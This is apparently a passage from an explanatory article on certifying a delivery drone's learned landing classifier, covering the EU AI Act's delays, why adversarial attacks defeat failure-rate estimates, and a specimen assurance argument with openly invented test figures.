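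An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 15 will still not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Lawmakers must instead take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries, which is why EASA's proposal refers to the Act.

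### Why an attacker has no failure rate

The calculation of failure-free hours assumes that future flights will resemble the trial and that failures occur at random. Neither assumption holds when someone is trying to cause a failure.

Suppose only one camera frame in 10¹⁵ makes the drone's network fail. In random use, the drone would meet such a frame about once in 14 billion hours, which satisfies even the limit for catastrophic failures. An attacker with a copy of the network could find a failing image in seconds and, if he can reproduce it in front of the camera, show it to every drone that arrives. Billions of earlier flight hours without an attack would not be evidence that such an attack would fail.

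One could try to include attacks by estimating how often they happen. If people attempt attack k at a rate of aₖ per hour and it succeeds with probability sₖ, the rate of successful attacks is

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

If a certificate covers attack k on every relevant frame, sₖ is zero, which testing cannot establish, and the engineer does not need to know how often anyone tries the attack. For the other attacks, her tests only show how well her own team can attack, and a better attacker may succeed more often. The attempt rates are no more reliable, since they may be near zero until someone posts a printable pattern online. The list may also omit attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

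Security engineers tend to rate how difficult an attack is instead of how often it occurs. Those ratings go out of date because published tools reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Aviation's security standard, DO-326A, deals with unauthorised *electronic* interaction with an aircraft. It is unclear whether this includes a printed adversarial pattern on a lawn, since the attacker never touches the aircraft's electronics. The planned EUROCAE report on information security would be a sensible place to settle this.

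### A specimen argument for the example drone

An assurance argument connects each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The example below is for automated drone landings, and its test results are invented. Before a landing, the recipient must confirm in an app that the spot is empty. The drone accepts an image classification of "clear" only if interval bounds computed in flight prove that changing each pixel value by up to one step would not alter the result.

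| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Who checks them in service | What voids the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone stops before any stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs | Braking proof: 17.2 m from 10 m/s | Braking of at least 4 m/s²; range error of at most 0.5 m | Operator's technicians test the sensor daily and review logged stops | Heavier parcels, new motors or a slower logged stop |
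| 2. In ordinary use, the network misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 independent trial approaches with a person present, and no misses | The trials represent the operating domain | Manufacturer reviews a random sample of landings each month | Retraining, flights outside the domain or too many misses |
| 3. Changes of up to one step per pixel value cannot turn "person" into an accepted "clear" | Interval proof for each accepted frame | The device computes the bounds soundly with the right weights | Flight computer recomputes a checksum every second | A new chip, compiler or set of weights without a new proof |
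| 4. Every decision takes at most 50 ms | Worst-case timing analysis | No other program causes a longer delay | Separate timer aborts the landing after a missed deadline | Any software change without a new analysis |
| 5. Other attacks rarely cause injury | Attack tests, recipient's confirmation and descent at 1 m/s | No reliable attack is known; recipients look before confirming | Manufacturer's security team follows incidents and new research | A working attack that the other measures do not stop |

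Claim 3 holds because an interval proof around the altered frame would also have to cover the original, for which the network outputs "person". When a frame has no proof, the drone waits or flies home, so low certified accuracy prevents deliveries instead of endangering people. On current networks, it might prevent many deliveries.

The numbers for accidental harm combine as follows. If the drone lands twice an hour, a person is on 1 spot in 100, the network misses 1 person in 10,000, and recipients wrongly confirm 1 occupied spot in 100, then the expected rate of landings on people is

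2 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This assumes that the network and the recipient make independent mistakes. Both could easily miss a child hidden under a blanket, so the true rate may be much higher. Claim 3 does not cover an attacker's sheet. If the sheet makes the network miss everyone, the network's factor rises from 0.0001 to 1, and the rate at the attacked spots becomes 10,000 times higher.

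An authority would probably concentrate on claim 5, which has no proof. It might also decide that landing on someone is serious enough to put the network at level A or B, for which neither EASA's initial policy nor the first edition of ED-324 offers a route to certification. The engineer could ask for credit for the monitor and the recipient's confirmation, but Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A design that hovers and lowers the parcel on a line might have a better chance of approval, because a labelling mistake would no longer land the drone on a person.

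The approval should also specify who can ground the fleet and how quickly. Unlike a worn motor, which affects one drone, a pattern that fools the shared network could work at every landing spot on the day it becomes public.
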